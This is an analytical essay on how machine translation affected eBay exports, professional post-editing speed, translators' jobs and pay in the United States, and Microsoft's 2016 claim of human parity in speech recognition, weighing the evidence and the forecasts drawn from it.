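Part of the answer is arithmetic. A purchase depended on two translations: the query had to find the right items, and the title had to make sense. Suppose that a bad translation at either point always loses the sale. Sales would then rise in proportion to the share of shoppers who get two good translations:

(91.4 / 84.4) × (90.2 / 82.4) ≈ 1.19

This predicts a rise of about 19%, close to the estimate from the comparison between countries. The match is probably luck, because many shoppers can guess what an item is from its photograph, and the calculation leaves out the sellers who listed more items abroad. But it makes the effect easier to understand. Two small improvements were multiplied together, and each was larger when measured as a reduction in failures than as a gain in points.

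eBay also had everything else in place. The site already had sellers, buyers, payment and delivery, and shoppers could go on searching exactly as before. Brynjolfsson told MIT News that few other changes were necessary for the company to benefit, and warned against expecting the same from most uses of machine learning. Sellers did eventually change what they listed, which is probably one reason why the effect grew, but nobody had to reorganise a business first.

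Errors also did little harm, because a shopper who saw a garbled title could look at the photograph, check the original English or scroll on. eBay was translating about 820 million characters a day in three languages, far more than human translators could handle. For nearly all of this text, the realistic alternatives were a worse machine translation or none, so the system could be useful even if its translations were much worse than a human's.

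Finally, the usual translation scores were a poor measure of how well a translated query worked in search. In an example from Guha and Heger, moving "used" to the end of "used musical instruments classical guitar" lowers the BLEU score to 71 out of 100, although the search results are the same. Conversely, "bags of genuine leather" and "genuine leather bags" are both correct translations of one Russian query, but the first returned 160 items and the second 47,000.

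eBay's other launches that year allow a rough test of whether a bigger gain in BLEU brought a bigger rise in exports.

| Launch | Gain in BLEU points | Rise in exports, compared with other trade on eBay | Extra growth per word of title |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US exports to Latin America (Spanish) | 4.2 | 17.5% | 1.06% |
| British and Irish exports to France, Italy and Spain | 3.1, 1.8 and 4.2 | 13.9% | 0.80% |
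| Exports from English-speaking countries to Russia | 9.5 | 17.1% | 0.54% |

Russian had by far the largest gain in BLEU and the smallest effect per word. I wouldn't read too much into this, because Russia annexed Crimea soon after the launch and sanctions followed. Measured against offline exports, the estimated rise for Russia was only 5.8% and not statistically significant. The researchers caution that BLEU scores are not comparable across language pairs, so there is no common rate for converting BLEU points into trade.

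### Later experiments in online shops

Amazon could better test the same relationship because it could randomly assign shoppers to different systems. Zhang and Misra (2023), in *Machine Translation Impact in E-commerce Multilingual Search*, report A/B tests on six language pairs, lasting about four weeks on average. The improved systems scored about five BLEU points higher than their controls, slightly more than eBay's gain. Sales rose a lot for the pairs the researchers had classed as high-impact and little or not at all for the low-impact ones. The researchers do not publish the sales figures, so these effects are hard to compare with eBay's.

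The researchers had predicted the difference from search quality. For each language pair, they measured how much one extra BLEU point raised a search score from 0 to 100, which is higher when products people buy appear nearer the top. When a specialised system's translations replaced untranslated queries, each BLEU point raised the score by 1.04 points for Malayalam speakers in the Indian shop but only 0.11 for Portuguese speakers in the Spanish one. Portuguese and Spanish share many words, so an untranslated query may already find the right product.

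Amazon also tried a narrower fix for two language pairs, Portuguese–Spanish and Dutch–German. Its engineers corrected the translation of particular terms in only 3–5% of queries. This had much more impact than the general improvement, even though it would hardly change a score averaged over all queries.

The best recent experiment on query translation found a much smaller effect than the eBay study. For *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) worked with a large cross-border retailer that randomly split 1.85 million shoppers searching in Arabic, Japanese or Polish into two halves. One half got basic query translation. The other half had their queries rewritten by generative AI, which tried to infer what they wanted. Sales were 2.9% higher in the generative AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to nearly 6%.

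This is consistent with the eBay result. The retailer changed only the queries, and each test lasted nine days, so sellers had no time to respond. Both halves also saw the same market, so the comparison would miss any benefit from new listings. eBay's effect was also small in the first months. Across the retailer's AI experiments, Fang and colleagues found that less experienced shoppers gained more, as they had on eBay. I think 2.9% is the better guide to the short-run effect of better query translation alone, and the eBay estimates are a rougher guide to the effect when titles improve too and sellers adjust.

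### From one website to world trade

All these studies rely on companies that chose what to share. eBay supplied the data for the 2018 paper and limited which summary figures the researchers could publish, and at least one researcher disclosed a possibly relevant financial relationship. Fang and colleagues include an employee of the retailer and two people who consulted for it. A company whose new system had failed would have had less reason to cooperate, though none of this makes the results wrong.

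A larger limitation is that eBay was a small part of trade. If its share of US exports to Latin America was also about 1.4% in the relevant categories, a 13.1% rise in the value of eBay's exports would add only about 0.2% to total exports in those categories. The net gain would be even smaller, since some buyers presumably bought on eBay what they would otherwise have bought from another importer.

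*The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) combines the eBay result with older models of trade between countries, and estimates that halving the remaining language barrier between two markets would raise trade between them by about 16%. It also cautions against taking the precise numbers too seriously, because both the models and the natural experiment are imperfect. Economists at the World Trade Organization projected in 2025 that AI could raise world trade by 34–37% by 2040. Their scenarios also include trade in AI services and higher productivity, so translation would account for only part of that rise.

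## How much time machine translation saves professionals, and a forecast drawn from it

Hardly any of the text on eBay would have gone to a human translator. When customers do pay for a translator, the usual way to use machine translation is post-editing, in which the software drafts each sentence and a professional checks it against the original and corrects it. In experiments, this has cut working time by from under a tenth to over a third. Two projects have also plotted the time saved as a curve. Their measurements are useful, but the forecasts drawn from them are much less reliable.

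### Why editing time is a better measure than BLEU

In the earlier example of the late delivery, a post-editor would read the correct paraphrase, which scored zero on BLEU, and leave it unchanged. The high-scoring output, "the delivery will arrive before Monday", is missing only the word "not", but noticing that takes the editor longer than typing the word.

Counting an editor's corrections is therefore not a reliable way to measure how long they take. Some agencies track edit distance, the number of characters the editor changed, and some base pay on it. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, compared edit distance with speed in one agency's records. The records, from TranslateMedia, covered 90 million words and 879 linguists from January 2019 to June 2021. Edit distance did not correlate strongly with speed. Post-editing was usually, but not always,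 faster than translating from scratch, and speeds varied so much that averages could mislead.

The agency's managers chose which jobs to post-edit, partly according to how well machines handled that kind of text. Its records therefore can't show how much time post-editing would have saved on the other jobs. For a direct comparison, Terribile cites earlier experiments, with speeds in words per hour:

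| Text | From scratch | Post-editing | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novel | 503 | 685 | 27% |
| Banking and finance, German–French | 585 | 934 | 37% |
| Banking and finance, German–Italian | 453 | 495 | 8% |

The last two rows come from the same study and subject area, yet the saving differs by a factor of more than four. Speed also varied among 20 European Commission linguists, whose averages ranged from 450 to 720 words an hour when translating from scratch and from 410 to 910 when post-editing. The slowest post-editor was therefore slower than anyone translating from scratch.

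Industry figures tend to be more optimistic. Slator's *Human Translation Speed 2023* cites 2,000 to 3,000 words a day without machine help and up to 7,000 with it, but this compares output on a typical day with output on a very good day.

An editor who overlooks a missing "not" in a machine translation finishes sooner, so shorter editing times are an improvement only if the finished translations are as good as before.

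### Translated's time to edit

Translated, a translation company in Rome, has recorded editing times for over a decade. Its measure, time to edit, is the number of seconds a professional spends on a passage per word of the original. In December 2022 Translated announced that the average had been falling steadily and used the trend to forecast a "singularity".

According to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023), the average editing time was about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 and about 2 seconds at the time of the announcement. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* describes the sample as more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 translators, and graphs the trend without listing yearly averages. It projects a fall to 1 second. The company argues that a top professional would then take no longer to check a machine's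 translation than to check a colleague's.

A fall of 1.5 seconds in seven years is 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, the remaining one-second fall would take another 4.7 years, and the trend would reach its target around the start of 2027. If the two figures are eight years apart, the date becomes 2028.

But nobody can check a translation in no time at all, so the line has to bend somewhere. Suppose that 1 second is a floor, and that each year removes the same share of whatever time remains above it. The gap above the floor shrank from 2.5 seconds to 1, or by about 12% a year, which gives

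time to edit = 1 + 2.5 × 0.877^t

where t is the number of years since 2015.

| Year | Straight line (seconds per word) | Flattening curve (seconds per word) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2019 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 2030 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

If the straight line holds, professionals will be checking about 200 words a minute by 2030. People read a single text at roughly that speed, and checking a translation means comparing two. The flattening curve doesn't come within 0.1 seconds per word of its minimum until about 2040. Yet between 2015 and 2022, the line and the curve never differ by more than 0.2 seconds per word. Translated called its trend "surprisingly linear", which is some evidence for the line in those years, but a small change in the kind of text could mask a difference of that size.

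Logrus Global, a competitor, objected to the straight line early on. Its paper *The path to signularity is not linear* argues that each improvement in an AI system takes far more resources than the last, so progress should slow and might never reach the target. The paper compares two translation models that were further trained on specialised text. The model with 7.6 million parameters scored 0.49 on hLEPOR, an automatic metric, and the model with 4.7 billion scored 0.60.

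Translated agrees that each further improvement takes more resources than the last. It explains the straight line by saying that computing power, data and the efficiency of algorithms have also grown exponentially, so the two effects roughly cancel. The dispute is therefore about whether those inputs will keep growing fast enough, which can't be determined from past editing times.

### What goes into the average

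Two seconds a word is 1,800 words an hour, about twice the fastest average in the experiments above. The speed is probably this high partly because Translated dropped every sentence that took more than 10 seconds a word, assuming that the translator had been interrupted or the sentence was unusually complex. It also counted only six languages that machines handle well, and it picks its translators for performance. The figure is best read as the time per word a good translator spends on an ordinary sentence, not the pace of a whole job.

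The company also dropped sentences that needed no correction, an odd choice for a forecast about perfect translation because it leaves perfect translations out of the average. This probably makes progress look slower than it was. If half of all sentences now need no change and far fewer did in 2015, translators have saved more time than the curve shows. Leaving out large customers, whose customised systems did better than average, also makes performance look worse, so these choices do not look like an attempt to flatter the product.

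A change in the mix of texts is a more serious problem. Suppose easy texts always take 1.5 seconds a word and hard ones always take 4. If the share of easy texts rises from 20% to 80%, the average falls from 3.5 seconds to 2 with no improvement in translation. Nothing suggests the real change was this large, but without separate figures for each kind of text, an outsider can't tell how much of the actual fall the change in mix explains.

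Translated has better evidence that the editors and their software didn't simply get faster. The time the editors spent on translations that were already perfect stayed stable, and so did the quality of the finished work.

The 1-second target is uncertain too. In a small experiment that Terribile describes, subject experts post-edited a technical text, and professional linguists then revised it at 1,752 words an hour, or about 2.1 seconds a word. If 2 seconds were the right comparison, machines would already have reached "singularity" in 2022. By Translated's own count, machine translation then had about 50 errors per thousand words, compared with about 10 after a top translator's review.

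The goal has also changed. Translated's *Time to Edit (TTE)* defines singularity as the point where editing time approaches zero. Editing time can't get that low while someone still reads the text, however much machine translation improves.

### Whether the line held

Translated does not appear to have published a newer average for seconds per word, so it is unclear from public records whether the 2026 average is closer to 1.1 or 1.6.

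Translated made a bolder forecast in *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024), saying it expected to reach singularity in 2025 with the next version of Lara, its new translation model. By then the company was tracking progress by a different measure, which it reports in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities*: errors per thousand words in chats, reviews and product descriptions. Lara made fewer errors than the company's median professional translator. In a separate test on mostly business text, though, reviewers judged only 65% of Lara's sentences suitable for professional use.

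The 2025 date seems to have passed without singularity. Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) announces the largest quality gain between any two versions of Lara and wins over much larger general models in blind tests, but it does not claim singularity. Translated had promoted this milestone for more than three years and would presumably have announced reaching it. Its *The world’s most reliable AI translator* reports that professionals rated 82% of Lara 3's output perfect. The original forecast, for 2027 or 2028, could still come true.

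Translated sells the product whose progress it measures, so it has a reason to publish flattering figures and withhold others. Its *Lara 3 Overview* (2026) advises customers to ask what a vendor's "business model rewards them for saying", and applies that advice to Translated's own comparisons. It also recommends time to edit as a measure for buyers, but reports Lara 3's results as approval rates.

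### From translation to general intelligence

Translated's *The march towards AI singularity and why it matters* treats the trend as a sign of progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can learn any intellectual task a person can. It argues that good translation requires a deep understanding of what a text is about, so a machine that has mastered translation must have mastered much else.

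This may be true of perfect translation of any text, but the forecast is much more modest. Marco Trombetti, the company's chief executive, told TNW that it applied to "the top 10 languages in a context of average complexity", and that for some rare languages and subjects the moment might never come. A system that can only translate could meet that standard.

General ability has also recently led to better translation, rather than the reverse, as general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro rose to the top of translation rankings by human evaluators. Trombetti's weaker claim, that translation is a good predictor of what comes next in AI, has more support. As TNW notes, researchers used the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for translation before OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

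### Merali's experiment with 13 models

Translated's figures come from real work, but they can't isolate the effect of better software. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) does so with an experiment, though its tasks were short and somewhat artificial. Merali recruited 300 professional translators through freelance websites to translate from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text alone and then five more, of about 90 words each, for a total of 1,800 tasks. Each translator was randomly assigned to do the later five either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Three experienced translators graded the results out of seven, and a grade of six or more earned a bonus.

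Help from any model cut the average time by 31%, from 601 seconds to 414. Time per word fell from about 6.8 seconds to 4.7, which fits the earlier experiments well. The estimate is rough because only 108 of the 1,500 later tasks were done without a model's help. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 14% to 48%.

The main question was how the time saved depends on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. When the model was trained with ten times the compute, translators finished 12.3% sooner, and their grades also rose by a quarter of a point, or 0.18 standard deviations.

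Merali's 12.3% figure assumes that each tenfold increase in model compute saves a fixed number of seconds. The estimated saving is about 51 seconds, which is 12.3% of the 414-second average. A second version of the analysis assumes that each increase saves a fixed share of the time, and gives about 9%.

The choice affects forecasts. Training compute for the leading models grew about 5,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and Merali cites a projection of similar growth over the following six years. A 5,000-fold increase equals 3.7 tenfold increases.

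| Each tenfold step saves | Time after 5,000 times the compute | Time after another 5,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51 seconds | 224 seconds (46% less) | 34 seconds |
| 12.3% of the remaining time | 255 seconds (38% less) | 157 seconds |
| 9% of the remaining time | 291 seconds (30% less) | 204 seconds |

All the rows start from 414 seconds and still roughly agree after one such increase. After two, in the first row, a person reads, checks and corrects a 90-word translation in 34 seconds, and the time reaches zero soon afterwards. The experiment covered only a little more than two tenfold steps, which is too short a range to tell whether the trend is a straight line or a curve. Time to edit has the same problem, although the measurements here are much cleaner.

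The gain also varied widely between translators. Merali split them by how long they took on the first, unaided text. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the slower half's time by 21.1% and the faster half's by 4.9%, though the second figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper calls the two groups low-skill and high-skill, but the split is based on speed on one short text, so a slow, careful translator would count as low-skill. Still, a forecaster who applied the average of 12.3% to the fastest professionals would probably overestimate the time they save.

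### From translators to the US economy

Merali then estimates that AI could raise US productivity by 6.9% over ten years. The method comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied four numbers: the share of tasks that AI affects, the average saving on those tasks, labour's share of their cost, and the share of those tasks that would be profitable to automate.

| | Tasks affected | Saving | Labour's share | Profitable share | Result |
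| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 27% | 57% | 23% | 0.7% |
| Merali | 19.9% | 61.2% | 57% | 100% | 6.9% |

The second result is almost ten times the first, but the translation experiment accounts for the smaller part of the difference. Raising the saving from 27% to 61.2% multiplies the result by 2.3. Raising the profitable share from 23% to 100% multiplies it by 4.3, and the experiment provides little evidence for that change. Merali points out that the 23% came from research on computer vision, which may need expensive cameras, whereas the models in the experiment cost less than a dollar to run in total. That is a good reason to raise the figure, but not to 100%, since a firm also has to pay for setting up the software, checking its output and changing how people work. With the original 23%, the second result would be 1.6%.

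The 61.2% figure also has two problems. Merali scaled up savings from earlier studies of call centres and office writing, assuming that better models would help those workers in the same proportion as they help translators. Merali also extrapolated to models with about 100,000 times the compute of the largest in the experiment. The paper argues that the first assumption is cautious because translation is among the occupations most exposed to AI, so weak models should already have produced an unusually large part of the possible gain there.

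### Consultants, analysts and managers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a new paper with the same main title as the first, tested whether the pattern extends to other jobs. Merali gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Each additional year of model progress cut the time by about 8%. Ten times the compute cut it by about 6%, half the effect in translation, but the 6% estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

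The gains came mostly from analysis and writing tasks, where time fell by 10.7% a year. For tasks that required several steps with other software, time fell by 4.8% a year, which was not statistically significant. Participants could only chat with the model by text, so the 4.8% figure is a poor guide to how much time AI agents would save if they could operate the software themselves.

Merali also had experts grade the quality of what the models produced on their own for the analysis and writing tasks. Those grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 working alone and about 4.3 working with a model, regardless of which model they had. They improved on a weak model's draft, but with a strong model their work was worse than what the model produced alone.

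A forecaster who tracked only the grades of the models' own output would have wrongly expected the assisted work to get steadily better. Merali suggests that people bring the output back toward their own standard. Some may also have used the model little, since participants rated their use of it at 3.6 out of 5 on average. The translators in the earlier experiment produced better work with larger models, so the lack of improvement here does not apply to all work done with AI.

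Although compute had a weaker effect in this experiment, the forecast for the US economy is almost three times as high, at about 20% over ten years. Merali starts from an 81% rise in base earnings per minute from using any model, projects it to 175% by the middle of the decade, and enters that figure in Acemoglu's formula as the saving. But the formula requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time for each task. Using 64% lowers the estimate to about 7%, even if every affected task is profitable to automate.

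## Translators' jobs and pay since Google Translate

A translator who works 30% faster may end up with more work, the same work at a lower rate, or no work, depending on what clients do. In the United States, the number of employed translators and interpreters grew more slowly after about 2010, when Google Translate was still fairly poor. Growth sped up again around 2016, when the service became much better, and employment fell only after 2019. Freelancers lost work sooner, and rates per word fell much further than headcount. The labour market responded to machine translation, but the trend in BLEU scores would have been a poor predictor of when it would respond.

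### Employment in the United States

The longest record is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly survey of employers. It leaves out the self-employed, and it counts translators together with interpreters, who work with spoken or sign language.

| May of | Employees | Average growth per year since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | 25,410 | |
| 2007 | 33,680 | 9.8% |
| 2011 | 47,950 | 9.2% |
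| 2015 | 49,650 | 0.9% |
| 2019 | 58,870 | 4.4% |
| 2021 | 52,170 | −5.9% |
| 2025 | 52,060 | −0.1% |

The early figures are from the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* and its editions for May 2007 and May 2011. The later ones are from *Interpreters and Translators Salary* on WageDex, a private site that reprints the official series. The Bureau changed its job classification in 2019, so small differences between figures from before and after the change mean little.

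*How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 Financial Times newsletter, links the slowdown in translators' employment growth after 2011 to the spread of Google Translate. But growth picked up between 2015 and 2019, while neural systems were replacing phrase-based ones. If better machine translation had been the main influence on employment, growth should have been weak in those years.

Vacancies followed a similar pattern. For *Not lost in translation*, the OECD tracked online job advertisements for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. The number of advertisements for translators and interpreters hardly changed, according to *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals*, a summary by Lightcast, which supplied the data. A 2024 public-radio report, Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs*, cited 49.4% growth in American jobs in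 the occupation between 2008 and 2018. If that figure comes from the same employer survey, about half of the growth had already happened by 2011, so the figure makes growth in the later years look a little stronger than it was.

Employers had 6,810 fewer interpreters and translators in 2025 than in 2019, and 6,700 of those jobs had gone by May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. That timing does not fit well with a delayed effect of neural translation. The pandemic is an obvious possible cause, since schools and hospitals employ many interpreters, and Slator's *US Bureau of Labor Statistics releases 2020 data* puts the low point of its index of hiring in the language industry at July 2020. But the pandemic does not explain why the jobs had not come back by 2025.

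The Financial Times calculates that translators' share of all US employment is now almost 20% below its peak, while the number of translators is only about 12% below its peak. Much of the difference is because employment grew in other occupations but not in translation.

Counting interpreters with translators probably hides some of the loss of translation jobs. If an occupation is half translators and half interpreters, and translators fall by 20% while interpreters rise by 10%, the total falls by only 5%. Something like this may have happened after 2021. In the industry group that includes translation agencies, the number of interpreters and translators fell by 11%, from 20,490 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' May 2021 figures to 18,150 in its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. Over the same period, the number in schools rose from 9,710 to 10,270, and the national total barely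 changed.

The table also excludes the self-employed. Slator reported a separate official estimate that includes them, of 78,300 jobs in 2023, 32% of which were self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now gives 73,900 jobs for 2025, 28% of which were self-employed. Self-employment therefore fell from about 25,000 to 21,000, which accounts for almost all of the 4,400 fall in total jobs.

By contrast, Census Bureau data cited in the radio report show that the number of translators grew 11% between 2020 and 2023, probably in part because of the recovery from the pandemic. For an occupation this small, survey error can easily be as large as a year's change.

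### Llanos-Paredes and Frey's comparison of local areas

National employment totals mix the effect of machine translation with those of recessions, immigration and the pandemic, so a 2025 study by Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets within the United States. They measured use by how often people in each area searched for Google Translate. After Google released the service as a phone app in 2010, translator employment did worse in areas where people used it more.

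*AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), Coconote's summary of the research, reports that growth in translator jobs was 0.7 percentage points lower for each 1% increase in the use of machine translation. In *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, Frey estimates that this amounted to about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023.

The estimated 28,000 jobs are ones that employers and clients never created, rather than jobs that people lost. The official count including the self-employed was 58,400 in 2010, according to the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators*, and it rose by 19,900 over the next 13 years. If the estimate is right, the count would have risen by about 48,000 without machine translation, which removed more than half of that growth.

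A plain comparison between areas could mislead. If a city's exporters go out of business, it needs fewer translators, and the firms that survive may turn to a free tool to save money. Use would then rise where jobs fell without having caused the fall. The researchers therefore also used an instrumental variable. This is something that makes people in some areas use Google Translate more but has no other connection to translators' jobs. In the simplest version,

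effect of use on jobs = (difference in job growth associated with the instrument) / (difference in use associated with the instrument)

With invented numbers, if areas where the instrument is high have 2 points more use and 1.4 points less job growth, the estimated effect is −0.7 points of growth per point of use. This estimate is valid only if the instrument has no connection to job growth except through use. For example, if the instrument also tracked how fast local firms moved online, the estimate would include the effect of any work those firms began sending to translators elsewhere. Llanos-Paredes and Frey added placebo regressions, which look for the same effect in places or periods where it should not exist. These make a coincidence less likely, but they can't prove that the instrument is valid.

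Search volume is an imperfect measure of use. Gomes, in *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, reports that Gabriel Fairman, who founded the translation-software company Bureau Works, objects that people who search for Google Translate want to read a web page, while large companies buy translation through long-term contracts. That is true, but the measure only requires searches to be higher in areas where machine translation is more widespread. If searches track it loosely, the estimated job loss will usually be too small. Fairman also suggests that the missing jobs may exist in other countries. If so, the worldwide loss is smaller than the American loss of 28,000.

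A bigger difficulty is that translators can deliver written work by email. An agency in Chicago can hire a translator in Tucson, so it is not obvious why searches in Tucson should affect translators who live there. The connection is more plausible for interpreters, who often serve people nearby. Remote work also makes the national figure less certain, because comparing areas does not distinguish work that disappeared from work that moved to another area. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than the 28,000 figure.

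The study also found that demand for workers who knew Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese grew significantly less in areas with heavy use of machine translation, judging by millions of job advertisements. This may matter to more people than the study's other finding. The slowdown was milder in IT and engineering. Fairman's complaint that agencies rarely advertise for translators barely applies here, because a hotel or clinic that wants a Spanish speaker usually does advertise.

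### Freelance work after 2016 and after 2022

Online freelance marketplaces record each job as clients buy it, so they show changes earlier than a yearly survey. Google introduced neural translation for different language pairs at different times in 2016 and 2017. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* uses these staggered dates as a natural experiment and finds that human translators made fewer sales on one large marketplace after the switch. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) puts the fall at 13–20% for routine translations.

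This is probably the best causal evidence on translators' work. A recession or a change in the marketplace's fees would have affected all language pairs, and the switch came well before the pandemic. The evidence also links a known jump in quality to an almost immediate loss of work. Yet the number of Americans employed in the field rose by 11% between May 2016 and May 2018. A free tool can easily replace one-off jobs for strangers online, but hospitals do not dismiss their interpreters because Google Translate has improved.

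ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had a larger effect. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compares translators on a freelance marketplace with construction designers there, whose work ChatGPT should have affected much less. Translators' earnings from translation fell by about 30% relative to the comparison group. The Financial Times reports that new translation projects on major marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release. This figure has no comparison group, so it includes any general decline in online freelancing and any clients who took their business elsewhere.

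Surveys show that translators outside online marketplaces have also lost work. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, 36% of the translators who replied said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. These percentages are a poor guide to the whole profession, because many of the union's members translate books and people who have lost work may be more likely to reply.

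### Why pay fell before headcount

When an agency switches to post-editing, it needs the same person for less time, and it usually cuts the rate. The Financial Times interviewed a Czech subtitler, Petr Čermoch, who had been offered $5 per minute of video for translation and $1.50 for post-editing at one large agency. Another translator reported cuts of about 50% per word. These are a few interviews and not a survey, but they allow a useful calculation:

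new hourly pay / old hourly pay = (1 − cut in rate) / (1 − time saved)

The experiments on post-editing found time savings of 8% to 37%, with 31% in Merali's trial.

| Time saved | Hourly pay after a 50% cut in rate | Hourly pay after a 70% cut in rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 46% lower | 67% lower |
| 31% | 28% lower | 57% lower |
| 37% | 21% lower | 52% lower |

To earn the same after a 50% cut, a translator would have to work twice as fast, and the average gains in those experiments were all far smaller than that. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that checking a machine's version properly is harder than translating. Many experienced translators now refuse the work and less experienced people take it on, which keeps the number of translators up while their pay falls.

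According to *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), once an agency treats the machine's version as mostly finished, it can call the translator's contribution "fixing" and justify paying for it as low-skilled work. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a split market, with the cheaper end under threat while technology-related jobs in the language industry do quite well. Some of those jobs may go to former translators whom the official figures no longer count as translators.

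Official pay figures show a milder decline, partly because they exclude freelancers. The median wage of employed interpreters and translators rose by 16.1% between 2019 and 2025, according to WageDex, compared with 24.5% for the median occupation. It is still above the median for all American workers, at $60,170 a year against $50,980. The Financial Times finds that translators' typical pay is now consistently below the average for the whole economy. Both can be true because very high earners pull the average for all workers well above the median.

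### Why clients still hire people

In the 2024 radio report, Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, attributed the strong demand to clients ordering more translation when it becomes cheaper.

How much more translation clients must order to keep all translators employed depends on how they use the machines. If post-editing takes 31% less time than translating from scratch, the same translators can handle 45% more text, so orders must grow by 45% to keep the number of jobs steady. If machines also handle 30% of the text without a human, total orders must roughly double.

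China roughly fits the second case. 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, reports figures from an industry survey. Almost 30% of translation tasks there are fully automatic and about 40% are post-editing. The industry's output fell in 2025, although the number of practitioners grew by 0.9% to 6.87 million. The output figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation, so clients may have bought more translation than before, but from different firms. A count of practitioners that large must use a much looser definition of a translator than the American one.

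Most of the text that machines translate would never have gone to a human translator. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users. If all 73,900 American interpreters and translators translated 2,500 words every working day, they would produce about 4 billion words a month, or 0.4% of Google Translate's volume. The University of Edinburgh's *Future of AI* describes a 2022 survey of 1,200 people in which only about 2% of respondents' machine translations were for higher-stakes situations, such as dealing with health workers or the police.

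In those situations, clients pay someone to take responsibility for mistakes as well as to translate. Von Ahn said that people translate all the buttons in Duolingo's app because an error on a "purchase now" button would be expensive. American civil-rights law requires courts and schools to provide language services. A better score does little to change this directly. A hospital that can't judge a Vietnamese translation needs someone to vouch for it whether the system makes one serious error in a hundred documents or one in a thousand, at least until insurers and courts accept the system's record instead.

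### How long the delay was

The delay between good scores and lost jobs depends heavily on which scores and which losses one picks.

| Starting point | Effect on work | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's neural systems, 2016–17 | Fewer routine freelance sales | Almost none |
| Google's neural systems, 2016–17 | Fall in US employees after May 2019 | 2–3 years |
| Google's neural systems, 2016–17 | Fall in total US jobs, including the self-employed, 2023–25 | 6–9 years |
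| Microsoft's claim of human parity, 2018 | Fall in US employees after May 2019 | About 1 year |
| Microsoft's claim of human parity, 2018 | Fall in total US jobs, including the self-employed, 2023–25 | 5–7 years |

The short delays for employees are doubtful because the decline might have started several years later without the pandemic. The slowdown in hiring around 2010 does not fit in the table because it came about six years before the jump in quality. If Llanos-Paredes and Frey are right about its cause, machine translation was already holding down employment when its output was plainly worse than a professional's.

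An estimate of "a few years, perhaps nearly ten" is about as precise as the evidence allows for headcount, and it is based on one small occupation in one country. Freelance sales changed far sooner, so freelance rates and the number of new contracts would probably be better indicators of AI's effects on another profession than total employment.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects American jobs for interpreters and translators to grow by 2% between 2025 and 2035. Its main argument about AI is that computers can't yet match human translators in most cases. The WMT ratings make that hard to defend for ordinary text in widely used languages, and the Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping the human editor altogether. An earlier official forecast, reported by Slator, was 80,300 jobs by 2026, and the 2025 count was about 6,400 below that. The current forecast could still prove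 correct if demand for interpreters grows, but it would then be a poor guide to jobs for people who translate text.

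## The 2016 claim of human parity in speech recognition, and real telephone calls

Microsoft claimed human parity in speech recognition in October 2016, about a year and a half before it made the same claim for translation. The 2016 claim was about recorded telephone conversations, and it roughly held for one set of them. Four years later, commercial systems still got between a sixth and a fifth of the words wrong on real customer-service calls. The best systems are much better now, but they still find conversation far harder to transcribe than speech read aloud, and the gap in accuracy between accents has not reliably narrowed.

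### Switchboard and the claim

Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic such as sport or politics. Researchers began using it in the 1990s. The standard test, from 2000, has 40 speakers and about two hours of audio, with each side of the call recorded separately. The test was hard for a long time because people who talk freely hesitate, restart sentences and swallow words.

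Error rates then fell quickly. Saon, Kurata and colleagues write in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that the best word error rate (WER) had been 14% a few years earlier. Microsoft reached 6.2% in September 2016 (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System*) and 5.9% a month later. The team had measured the same 5.9% for professional transcribers, and called its next paper *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). A revised version of that paper reports 5.8% for the system.

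The test from 2000 has a second part, CallHome, which consists of calls between friends and family, who talk more casually and about anything they like. Microsoft's system had a WER of 11.0% on these calls, nearly twice its rate on Switchboard.

### Why the human figure moved

Before 2016, researchers usually quoted 4% as the human error rate on such calls, but the only source for that number was a "personal communication". To get a better estimate, Xiong and colleagues added the test recordings, without comment, to the weekly batch of a company that transcribed Microsoft's data. One person typed out each clip and a second corrected it. They heard the same short, isolated clips as the machine.

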